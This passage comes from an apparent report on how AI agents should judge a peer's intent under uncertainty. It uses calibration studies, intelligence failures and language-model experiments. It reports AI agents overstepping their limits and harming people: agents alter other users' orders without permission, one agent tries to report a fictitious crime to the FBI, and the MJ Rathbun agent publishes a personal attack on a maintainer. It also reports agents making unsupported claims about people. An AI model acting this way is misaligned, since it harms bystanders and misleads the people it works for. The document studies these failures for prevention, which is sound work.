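| API key | A budget for running jobs on a language model | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Merge queue | Time to add code fixes before a release | Value of added fixes, compared with the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70% | 85% |
| Personal assistant | A group food order or a booking | One user's special request honored | 44% | 88% |

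(The clinic figures are for cases in which the facts about a patient arrived over several calls.)

The personal assistant environment shows most clearly how a report can fail to correct a mistaken view. One user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Across four models, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of completed team episodes, but had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. Agents with the request in view were much more likely to honor it.

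The researchers reran failed episodes with a check that blocked an order until the agent placing it had read all its messages. The request survived in 73.1% of these reruns with Opus 5 and 62.3% with Sonnet 5. Some of that was chance, since the request also survived in 45.5% and 30.3% of reruns without the check. The check therefore added about 28 and 32 percentage points.

Allowing only a lead agent to place the order made almost no difference. Written house rules telling agents to get permission before changing someone else's items helped, but less than the coordinator did. Even with the rules, agents made more than 90% of the harmful changes to another user's items before that user's agent had sent any message. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) likewise found that group chat and mutual criticism did not reliably make teams behave as safely as a single agent. Giving one agent responsibility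 for the safety of the whole system did work. That agent had a duty to look for problems, whereas the lead in the food order only controlled the last step.

Agents sometimes fail even when they have the relevant facts. In 57% of the cases where Opus 5's teams failed to book a clinic patient in time, the agent handling the case had every fact about the patient's urgency when it took its last action. Across the clinic tests, Opus 5's teams did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), although they could still share notes on patients.

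In 58% of the personal assistant episodes with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5, at least one agent also made a claim about a person that nothing it had seen supported. Opus 5 itself identified these claims, and the researchers did not compare its judgments with those of people, so the rates are uncertain. They also did not show that the claims caused the failed orders. But an agent that receives such a claim may take it for something the user said, and the check on unread messages would not prevent this. Agents that pass on what a user wants should therefore quote the request or say that they are guessing.

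## Stating confidence and checking it against outcomes

An agent that tells others it suspects sabotage should also give them a probability. They can use it in their own decisions and, after enough cases, compare the agent's probabilities with how often sabotage actually occurred. A word such as "possible" is much less useful for either purpose.

### Words and numbers

In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds he had meant. Kent said 65%, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

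Kent proposed fixed ranges for a few expressions, such as 75% give or take 12 percentage points for "probable". Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that this gave language a false precision. ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, uses a similar system in its current standard, ICD 203. *Analytic Standards* (2015), as the directive is titled, sets seven ranges, from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%).

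Even a fixed range can be too wide for a decision. "Very unlikely" covers 5% to 20%. With the invented losses used earlier, a lockout has the lower expected loss when the probability is above one sixth, or about 17%. An agent should therefore leave a peer alone at 10% and lock it out at 19%, although "very unlikely" describes both.

ODNI uses "confidence" for a separate matter, how well the evidence and reasoning support a judgment. In the example of the five reversals, the agent put the probability of sabotage at 20%, but other reasonable priors would have given anything from 5% to 55%. An agent with good records of past incidents might also say 20%, but its figure would be much less likely to change when somebody checked the records.

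ODNI tells analysts not to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence. Confusion has persisted, according to a 2019 paper from the US government's National Intelligence University. Agencies disagreed about what the confidence levels meant, and most reports seemed to use "moderate". The paper also points out that probability and confidence are connected, so it makes no sense to call an invasion almost certain and then express low confidence in that judgment. Weak evidence should have kept the probability further from 100%. The agent could avoid the problem by reporting "20%, or 5% to 55% depending on how common sabotage is here" and naming the records that would narrow the range.

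### Scoring five forecasts by hand

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose an agent judges five cases of interference and later learns the truth about each.

| Case | Stated probability of sabotage | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
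| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared differences add up to 1.14, so the score is 1.14 / 5 = 0.228. This is only slightly better than the 0.25 the agent would have scored by answering 50% every time. Most of the total comes from case 1. If the agent had said 60% there instead of 90%, its score would have been 0.138.

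Squaring the differences makes honesty the best policy. If an agent believes that sabotage has probability *q* but states *p*, its expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is zero when *p* = *q*, so neither exaggeration nor hedging improves the expected score. For the same reason, developers can use the score as a training reward. The second term depends only on how uncertain the case is. Scores from different sets of cases are therefore hard to compare, and an agent that faces only easy cases can score well with little skill.

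### Why one case is not enough

To see whether an agent is overconfident, an evaluator has to group its forecasts by stated probability and count how many in each group came true. Here is an invented record of 100 judgments.

| Stated probability of sabotage | Judgments | Actual sabotage | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| 30% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 70% | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 90% | 20 | 12 | 60% |

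The last row is strong evidence of overconfidence. If the cases are independent, an agent with calibrated 90% judgments would do this badly in only about one of every 2,400 sets of 20. The third row is much weaker evidence, because a calibrated agent would get 11 or fewer right out of 20 about 11% of the time.

A single wrong judgment made with 90% confidence shows very little about an agent's calibration, since a calibrated agent is wrong about one time in ten at that level. Even a calibrated agent would get at least two of five such judgments wrong about 8% of the time. But one failure is enough to refute a claim of complete certainty. Separately from checking the outcome, a reviewer can also criticize a single judgment by looking at the evidence the agent had.

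### Outcomes that never appear

Building such a table requires learning what the others intended, and often nobody finds out. No one attacked Yugoslavia in 1951, but that doesn't show whether Moscow had considered it. Kent points out that the Soviet leaders may not have made up their minds, in which case there was no settled intention to discover.

An agent can also prevent the act that would have shown whether it was right. Suppose the agent in the table locks out every peer it considers at least 80% likely to be a saboteur, and nobody investigates those cases. The last row then disappears from its record, and the typical gap between its stated probabilities and the observed shares falls from 16 percentage points to 10. The agent looks better calibrated because its worst judgments were never scored.

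Events that almost happen also make forecasts hard to check. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, imagine a forecast of a fatal clash between Chinese and Japanese forces by a certain date. If the date passes without one, a forecaster who gave it a high probability might say that it nearly happened or will happen soon. This may be true, but if forecasters can always say this, no outcome can show that they were wrong.

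A partial solution is to attach a checkable prediction to each judgment of intent. The Rust agent could predict that a human will confirm within a day that someone requested TypeScript. Investigators should check this even if the agent has already locked its peer out, because a lockout stops the peer from acting but doesn't erase its instructions. People judging a foreign government's intentions rarely have a record of its instructions.

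### Officials who were too sure

Friedman, in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), collected more than 60,000 probability judgments from 1,894 national security officials, most of them military officers. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and were studying at four advanced military colleges between 2015 and 2023. Each official judged 30 to 40 statements, estimating the chance that each was true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Others were predictions, for example about a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine.

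Statements that the officials considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The statements they considered more likely were true more often, so they had useful knowledge, but they lost its benefit by being too sure. Using words instead of numbers did not help much, since statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

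The officials also overestimated the probability of whichever claim they were asked about. For example, Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others how likely the reverse was. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110%. An agent that asks itself only "Is this sabotage?" may make the same mistake, which is another reason to estimate the probabilities of all its explanations together.

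Warning officials about overconfidence slightly improved their scores. A random group of 689 officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident, while 643 others did not. The warned group scored 0.274 and the others 0.291, where lower is better. Even the warned officials did worse on average than someone who always answered 50%. More than 90% of the improvement came from greater caution. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

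Friedman acknowledges that officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision. The results measure their quick intuitions, which may differ from the judgments in a finished intelligence report.

### Analysts who were not sure enough

A study of finished intelligence reports in Canada found the opposite. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given the forecasts numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports, and outside experts later coded the outcomes. In 94% of cases, the probability was on the correct side of 50%.

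The average Brier score was 0.074, which Mandel and Barnes divide into three parts:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The first number is the score someone would have received by always stating the overall share of events that happened. The second is how much the analysts improved on that score by telling likely events from unlikely ones. The third is how much poor calibration worsened their score, mainly through underconfidence, which was greatest on harder questions and those more important to policymakers.

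Mandel and Barnes corrected much of this afterwards by making the forecasts more extreme, for instance changing 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%. This reduced the typical gap between forecasts and outcomes from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. However, they tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to choose it, and it turned 90% into 100%, which leaves no room for surprises. They advise other organizations to study their own forecasts before copying the correction.

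### What could reconcile the two studies

The difference may be partly due to how the two groups worked. The Canadian analysts consulted colleagues, had their managers review each forecast and might have to defend it later, while Friedman's officials answered alone and had little to lose by being wrong. Nationality is unlikely to explain the difference, because Friedman found overconfidence at all four colleges, including the Canadian Forces College.

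The questions may also have been easier. Tetlock and Mellers point out that more than half of the Canadian forecasts had nearly perfect scores and 96% concerned events less than a year away. An account of the study in *Policy Options* adds that it is hard to be overconfident when you are usually right. Mandel and Barnes found more underconfidence on harder questions, which counts against this explanation. But their experts rated difficulty after the events, and Tetlock and Mellers object that even the "harder" questions may have been easy compared with those in other studies. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up that scored 2,013 forecasts, again found underconfidence and found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason for the analysts' skill.

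The same people can be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), Kelly and Mandel gave 70 Canadian analysts questions about city populations before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course. On average across both tests, the ranges that analysts were supposed to be 90% sure of contained the true figure only 56% of the time. On true-or-false questions, the analysts' confidence was 12 percentage points lower than their accuracy.

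The course made the analysts less confident on both tasks, which improved their ranges but made them even more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the analysts learned to be less confident rather than to recognize when they were likely to be right. Friedman's two-minute warning might therefore have made the forecasts in the Canadian reports worse. An agent needs a record of its own errors on similar judgments to know whether to raise or lower its confidence.

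Neither of the two large studies provides that record for judgments of motive. Mandel and Barnes took 3,881 judgments from the Canadian reports but left out the roughly one quarter that explained why something had happened. Analysts who can predict whether a government will attack may still be wrong about its reasons.

### Averaging several estimates

Averaging the probabilities of several analysts never gives a worse Brier score than the average of their separate scores. If three analysts put the probability of sabotage at 90%, 60% and 30%, their average is 60%.

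| | Average of the three separate scores | Score of the averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|
| There was no saboteur | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| There was a saboteur | 0.22 | 0.16 |

In both cases, the improvement equals the variance of the three forecasts, 0.06. Averaging therefore helps more when analysts disagree more, although the best analyst may still beat the averaged forecast.

An average can also be too cautious. Suppose two observers both start at 50%, and each reaches 80% from independent evidence. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by four, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, while the average stays at 80%. If both observers had seen the same evidence, 80% would be correct. The group therefore has to know what evidence each estimate is based on before it decides whether to average.

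Pooled forecasts can be very well calibrated. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, a crowd's probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by 4 to 7 percentage points, depending on how finely the researchers grouped the probabilities. This figure alone does not show how much of the accuracy came from pooling. Friedman warns that discussion can make errors worse when group members already hold similar views.

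### A language model looking for a hidden piece

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested language models on a version of chess in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's secret royal piece. From the fourth turn on, each player can secretly give royal status to a different piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and stated how likely each of the opponent's pieces was to be the royal one. The computer recorded which pieces were actually royal, so every stated belief could be scored later.

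The main model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google. In 62 cases, it captured a piece to which it had assigned at least a 50% chance of being the royal one, and it was right once. Over all its captures, its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.1445. A guess that treated all the opponent's remaining pieces as equally likely would have scored much better, at 0.0203.

A model can also win despite a false belief. In one game, a model put 70% on the royal piece being on one square and 20% on another, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece turned out to be the royal one. This example of the belief-action gap shows why an evaluator should not infer good judgment from a good result.

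The figure of 1 in 62 exaggerates how wrong the model was in general, because it covers only captures, and a piece that the model can capture is less likely than others to be the royal one. A good forecaster would have allowed for this. Across all turns, the model's beliefs were still worse than an equal guess, but by a smaller margin. No method that Joshi tried reliably beat an equal guess against this opponent, so the task may have been close to impossible. That would excuse the model for failing to find the royal piece, but not for being so confident about where it was.

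The results for other models come from very few captures. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 such cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24 with a shorter answer limit and 4 of 10 with a longer one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. The main model seems to have been unusually bad, but the samples are too small to rank the others. The location of a hidden piece is also simpler than a motive, even though the opponent chooses it.

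Larger and newer models still often guess when they don't know. In its AA-Omniscience test, the testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and does not penalize them for declining to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

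These rates don't directly measure calibration. The test's overall score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure, and even a calibrated model that did so would sometimes be wrong. The questions are also about facts rather than intentions. A model may have learned in training which facts it tends to get wrong, but it couldn't use that to work out what instructions a colleague received this morning.

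## Revising an explanation that has taken hold

An agent can start with a sensible explanation and end up badly wrong if it does not revise that explanation as evidence arrives. *Premature closure* means settling on one explanation before the evidence distinguishes it from the alternatives. After that, the agent tends to judge each new observation by whether it can be made to fit the explanation, and almost any single observation can be made to fit.

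### How contrary evidence loses its force

Suppose an analyst believes that a neighboring army is on exercise and puts the chance of an attack at 5%. Eight independent reports then arrive, each twice as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. Each report alone raises the chance only to about 10%, so the analyst decides each time that an exercise is still much more likely, files the report and assesses the next one starting from 5% again. Combining all eight reports would raise the chance to 93%.

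An agent can also lose track of its doubts when one judgment rests on another. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that a certain account belongs to a peer. If it does, the agent is 80% sure that the peer changed a file deliberately, and if so, 80% sure that the peer meant to obstruct the agent. The chance that all three judgments are correct is about 51%. But if the agent records the first two as facts, it will report 80% confidence in the third.

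An explanation that has been used to account for twenty observations looks stronger than one that has accounted for two, even if a rival would have fitted all twenty equally well. For a similar reason, students in experiments by Brenner and colleagues who read one side of a legal dispute were slightly more confident than those who read both.

### Israel in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. The day before, Israeli military intelligence still called war a "low probability" or even "lower than low". The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, put much of the blame on a belief known as "the conception". According to this belief, Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and disable its airfields, and Syria would attack only together with Egypt.

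The evidence against the conception was substantial. Both armies had deployed along the front lines in unprecedented strength, and intelligence staff had received numerous warnings. They explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise. According to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, later defended this reading by saying that Egypt had done the same in 1971, 1972 and May 1973, so an officer who saw it a fourth time would take it for a drill.

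Three harmless build-ups are only weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a pattern will continue after *n* unbroken cases as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For three cases this gives 80%, leaving a 20% chance that the next build-up is different. The rule doesn't account for how rare wars are, so 20% may be too high a starting point. But the October deployment was larger than the earlier ones, which made them a poorer guide.

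As long as analysts were sure that Egypt would not fight, they had a harmless explanation for even alarming news from the Syrian front. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that one intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack. David Elazar, the military chief of staff, said in testimony quoted by ynet that he had assumed the Egyptian drill would not turn into war because military intelligence was certain it would not.

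Certainty also reduced the search for new evidence. The Agranat Commission found that Zeira had additional means of collecting information that might have revealed something important, but did not use them.

American analysts did something similar. Jack Davis, a CIA analyst for decades, describes it in an essay reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016). A supervisor told him that the analysts had decided not to panic until they saw X. When X happened, they waited for Y, and then for Z, and by the time they saw Z the war had begun. The analysts had assumed that President Sadat of Egypt would not start a war he expected to lose. They learned later that he thought he would lose power if he did not risk one.

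Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that documents from the time contradict the commission's focus on the conception, and that one commission member had a conflict of interest because he had asked about a cabinet post. The commission also listed other failures, including the lack of a detailed plan for holding off a surprise attack on both fronts. The conception therefore better explains why the warnings had so little effect than why the first days of the war went so badly.

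### Iraq's weapons in 2002

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, investigators found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones and no attempt to rebuild the nuclear program after 1991.

US intelligence agencies believed that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons and intended to make more. The Robb-Silberman commission's *Case Study* (2005), part of a report to the president, accepts that this hypothesis was reasonable. Iraq had used chemical weapons before, and in 1991 the agencies had been surprised to learn how advanced its secret nuclear program was. But over time the hypothesis "hardened into a presumption", and analysts began to ask for proof that Iraq did *not* have such weapons.

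The main nuclear evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and analysts called this a "cover story". But Iraq would have said the same whether or not it had a secret program, so its statement was not evidence of one. The match with the declared rockets was evidence against a secret program, but the analysts largely disregarded it.

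Analysts treated other gaps the same way. When images from 2001 contradicted a source code-named Curveball, who had invented reports of mobile biological weapons plants, the analysts attributed the discrepancy to Iraqi deception. If both finding weapons and failing to find them count as signs of a hidden program, no search can show that the program does not exist.

*Case Study* uses *layering* to mean building one judgment on another without carrying the doubts forward. A senior analyst told the commission that specialists in chemical weapons had been coming to believe that Iraq did not have much of a chemical program. Curveball's false reports about biological weapons then made them more confident that it did, because a country hiding biological weapons would probably be hiding chemical ones too.

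Analysts also had images of ammunition depots that seemed to show more activity in 2002. They took some of this activity for the movement of chemical weapons and concluded that Iraq had recently enlarged its stockpile. They did not know how much their own side had increased its imaging of suspected Iraqi weapons sites. It had more than doubled since 2001, so much of the apparent increase in activity may have come from taking more pictures.

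Even agreement among the agencies was misleading. Without the tubes, the CIA would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The Department of Energy reached the same conclusion from Iraq's other purchases and activities, but did not believe that the tubes were for centrifuges. The phrase "most agencies believe" hid that these two each rejected a central part of the other's case.

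The October estimate included some doubts, but readers could easily miss them. The agencies admitted on page 13 that they knew less about the nuclear program than before the Gulf War, but by then the estimate had twice stated that Iraq was rebuilding it. Editors also removed phrases such as "we assess" from the summary.

The postwar investigators concluded that Saddam had destroyed his stockpiles after the Gulf War to get relief from sanctions, but kept obstructing inspectors because he also wanted to appear strong. The correct explanation combined two motives that the analysts had not considered together.

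### Israel in October 2023

On 7 October 2023, attackers led by Hamas, the group that ruled Gaza, killed nearly 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. The Israeli army released findings from its own inquiries in February 2025. Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) quotes a summary in which the army admits it had wrongly assumed Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war". Officers thought Hamas cared more about governing Gaza.

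Israel obtained an early version of Hamas's invasion plan, which it called "Jericho Wall", in 2018 and a more detailed version in 2022. According to ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, most senior officers who discussed the plan saw it as a framework for building up forces, not something Hamas might soon carry out. Some of those who reviewed the later version did not know about the earlier one, so they saw a single ambitious document rather than a plan Hamas had been developing for years.

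A non-commissioned officer known as "V." did take the plan seriously and warned that Hamas was training for it. A report by IDA, an American defense research institute, quotes a lieutenant colonel's reply: "It sounds imaginary to me."

Hamas's restraint also seemed to confirm the belief that it was deterred. It stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and another Palestinian group, in August 2022 and May 2023. But it would also have stayed out if it was saving its strength for a larger attack.

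The army drew the wrong conclusion from its own alarms. Intelligence officers warned of danger in April 2023, and when nothing happened, others dismissed the warning as a false alarm and a waste of resources. The Jerusalem Post reports that captured documents and interrogations later showed that Hamas had come close to invading three times, in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023.

On the final night before the attack, agents of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, noticed that Hamas members had activated 45 Israeli SIM cards. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) reports that they discounted this because a similar number had become active around the same time a year earlier. That was close to the date of the second near-invasion, so the earlier activation may also have been preparation for an attack. This is only a guess from the dates, but it shows why similar activity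 in the past is weak evidence of safety if nobody knows what it was for. The Shin Bet alerted other agencies at 3:03 a.m. that the activity could point to an attack. However, JNS's *There was no focal point on Oct. 7* reports that no level of military intelligence made a structured assessment of all the signs that night.

The published findings are limited because the army was investigating itself and did not release its full report. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reports that Israel still had no state commission of inquiry three years after the attack. Later reviewers, quoted by Israel National News, concluded that a lack of intelligence did not cause the surprise. But only a few people in Hamas knew the exact time of the attack in advance, so better analysis might have produced a warning without a date.

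Israel was too trusting in 1973 and 2023 and missed a real attack each time. American agencies made the opposite mistake in 2002, when they were too suspicious and concluded that Iraq had weapons that did not exist. This was partly an overcorrection, because the agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 and did not want to do so again.

### How much of this is hindsight

All three accounts come from people who knew the outcome. Davis warns that critics in this position overestimate how well they would have done, because the uncertainty has disappeared. Governments also set up inquiries after failures, not after analysts correctly judge something to be an exercise. Davis adds that experienced analysts' settled views give satisfactory answers most of the time. The three cases therefore can't show how often settled explanations are wrong, or whether analysts who changed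 their minds more readily would do better overall.

Part of the criticism still holds despite this objection, because it concerns what people could have checked at the time. The Robb-Silberman commission blamed the army specialists who called the tubes too precisely made for rockets without looking up the requirements for Iraq's own rocket or for comparable American ones. It did not blame analysts for failing to learn what only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew. The Agranat Commission likewise found that Elazar should have recommended extensive mobilization on 5 October even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear.

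The Robb-Silberman commission doubted that studying Saddam's political position would have changed the intelligence agencies' judgment about his weapons. Such study might still have made the agencies less certain, which would have mattered to anyone deciding whether to go to war.

### Language models that answer too early

Researchers can avoid much of the hindsight problem with language models by giving a model the same facts all at once or a few at a time and comparing the results. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues did this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), using 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving arithmetic problems and summarizing documents. They split each instruction into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The experiment covered 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations.

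In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to find how long he will take to have 60. The divided version gives the melting last. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will get three hours, and must then abandon that answer to reach the correct one, five hours.

Scores were on average 39% lower when the information arrived one piece at a time. Giving the model all the pieces in a single list preserved about 95% of the original score, so splitting the information explained little of the drop. In a smaller test, two models both did worse even when the information came in only two parts.

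The models became less consistent as well as less capable. Scores in their best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues attribute this partly to the models proposing full answers too soon, filling gaps with assumptions, and then relying too heavily on those answers. They also attribute it to the models giving too much weight to the first and last turns. Similarly, the model that Sobotka and colleagues probed seemed to retain an opponent's first and latest moves best. Two models that reasoned at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

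Laban and colleagues think their results understate the problem because the simulated user was simpler than a real one. The models they tested are also old by now, so the 39% drop may not hold for current ones. In a follow-up, *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that the models can do the task but misunderstand what the user intends. They significantly reduced the drop by adding a separate step to work out the user's intent. Both papers concern cooperative users, whose intent eventually becomes clear, but an agent judging a possible saboteur may never get all the information it needs.

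### Two agents that accused others

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business over a long period. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet thought an order had arrived before it had, and failed to restock the machine. It then decided to close the business, which the simulation did not allow. When the usual daily fee of $2 kept coming out of its account, it tried to report a financial cybercrime to the FBI.

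The last step followed from the one before, since a continuing charge would have been suspicious if the business had closed. But the charge was also good evidence that the business was still open, and the agent read it as evidence of a crime instead.

This was a single run with an old model, so it shows that such a chain of errors can happen but not how common it is. Later tests of the same kind may not show how common it is either. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that most such tests evaluate agents mainly by how much money they make, and that final results reveal little about why an agent failed.

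The second case involved a real person. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, the project had reserved that task for human contributors. The agent responded with a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

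In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls the agent's post an attack on his character. The agent had searched his coding history and personal information, and argued that he had acted out of insecurity and a wish to keep others out. It was correct that he had turned it away for being an AI. But secure and insecure maintainers alike would have followed the project's policy, so the rejection was not evidence of insecurity. The agent had seen one decision and attributed it to Shambaugh's character, although the published policy was enough to explain it.

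It is uncertain how much of this the agent did on its own. In a later post, copied on Longterm Wiki, Shambaugh says that the agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so nobody can easily trace the attack to one of them. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack. Ars Technica then added false evidence to the coverage by publishing quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It later admitted that AI had fabricated them.

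### Checks an agent can run

Before acting on an explanation, an agent can write down what would change its mind. Davis suggests that managers ask analysts a similar question: "What new evidence would make you change your key assumptions?" The Rust agent in Anthropic's experiment could record that it will drop the sabotage explanation if a human confirms that someone requested TypeScript. The record needs to be somewhere the agent can't quietly revise it. The American analysts in 1973 had named in advance the signs that would change their minds, but each time one appeared, they moved on to the next.

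An agent should also reread all the evidence together from time to time, preferably without its earlier conclusions in view. Laban and colleagues tested something close to this on four of their tasks. GPT-4o scored 59% when it received the information in pieces. Repeating everything at the end of the same conversation raised the score to 77%, while giving it the same pieces together in a new conversation produced 91%. The model's own earlier answers, still present in the first conversation, probably caused some of the remaining difference. An agent that suspects a peer could therefore give its raw observations, without the word "sabotage", to a fresh copy of itself and ask what might explain them.

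A second review of the evidence can still repeat the first one's conclusion. In September 2023, the Israeli army set up "red teams" to challenge its assumptions about Hamas, but ynet reports that they largely agreed with the prevailing view. A fresh copy of a model also interprets the evidence with the same tendencies as the original. Davis recommends structured methods for challenging assumptions, such as the analysis of competing hypotheses, but trials of that method were disappointing.

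Finally, an agent should record how confident it is in each underlying judgment along with its conclusion. Suppose the agent in the three-judgment example learns that several peers share the account, and its confidence that the suspect was using it falls from 80% to 30%. The chance that all three judgments are correct then falls from 51% to 19%. An agent that had saved only "the peer is obstructing me" would have no reason to revise that conclusion.

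American intelligence lacked such links in 2002. One Iraqi source was already known to be a fabricator, but the agency that had circulated his reports never recalled them, and his claims reached the October estimate and Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations. *Case Study* describes plans to link each report electronically to any later notice that its source had lied. An agent's notes could be linked the same way, so that withdrawing one report flags every judgment based on it.

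## Choosing an action while the intent is unknown

An agent often has to act before it knows why another agent is behaving as it does. Its choice should depend on how probable each explanation is and how much harm each mistake would do. A 20% chance of sabotage may be enough reason to make a backup, but even a 90% chance may not justify deleting a peer's account.

### When a lockout is worth the risk

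Suppose an agent can either lock a peer out of a shared system or wait. Locking out an innocent colleague costs 50, because the colleague loses unfinished work. Waiting while a real saboteur carries on costs 5, because the agent can repair most of the damage from a backup. The other two outcomes cost nothing. If *p* is the probability of sabotage, the expected loss is 50(1 − *p*) for the lockout and 5*p* for waiting. The lockout is better when

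50(1 − *p*) < 5*p*, which means *p* > 50/55 ≈ 0.91.

The odds of sabotage needed to justify a lockout depend only on the ratio of the two losses. Here a wrongful lockout is ten times as bad as needless patience, so the odds must exceed ten to one.

In the example of the five reversals, the agent estimated a 20% chance of sabotage when it considered that a colleague might have conflicting instructions, and a 95% chance when it did not.

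| | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from a lockout | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague on the list (20%) | 1.0 | 40 | Wait |
| Colleague missing (95%) | 4.75 | 2.5 | Lock out |

The evidence is the same in both rows, so leaving out one explanation reverses the decision. The agent that overlooked the colleague also thinks a lockout has an expected loss of only 2.5, but if 20% is the right figure, the expected loss is 40.

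### What an answer is worth

The agent could first ask a human whether anyone requested the changes. If the answer is always right, the agent will lock out only real saboteurs and lose nothing. The value of asking is therefore the expected loss of the better action without an answer, which is the smaller of 5*p* and 50(1 − *p*). This is 1.0 when *p* is 20% and 2.5 when *p* is 95%.

An answer is worth more to the agent at 95% confidence than at 20%, because at 95% it is about to lock somebody out, and doing so wrongly would be ten times as harmful as the mistake it risks by waiting at 20%. The value of an answer peaks at about 4.5, at the threshold, and falls to 0.5 at 99%. A question that takes up 0.5 worth of time and attention is therefore worth asking between 10% and 99%.

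The agent calculates these values from its own beliefs, so they are too low if it has overlooked an explanation. If the colleague is missing from its list, it values an answer at only 2.5, although the answer would reduce its expected loss by 40. It cannot correct for this because it doesn't know what it has overlooked, but it can ask questions to guard against an incomplete list as well as to choose between the explanations on it.

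### When the answer may be a lie

The calculation changes if the agent can ask only the suspect. Suppose a colleague always says truthfully that it has orders, while a saboteur sometimes falsely claims the same and otherwise reveals its intent.

| Value of asking the suspect | Saboteur never lies | Saboteur lies half the time | Saboteur always lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage at 20% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
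| Sabotage at 95% | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

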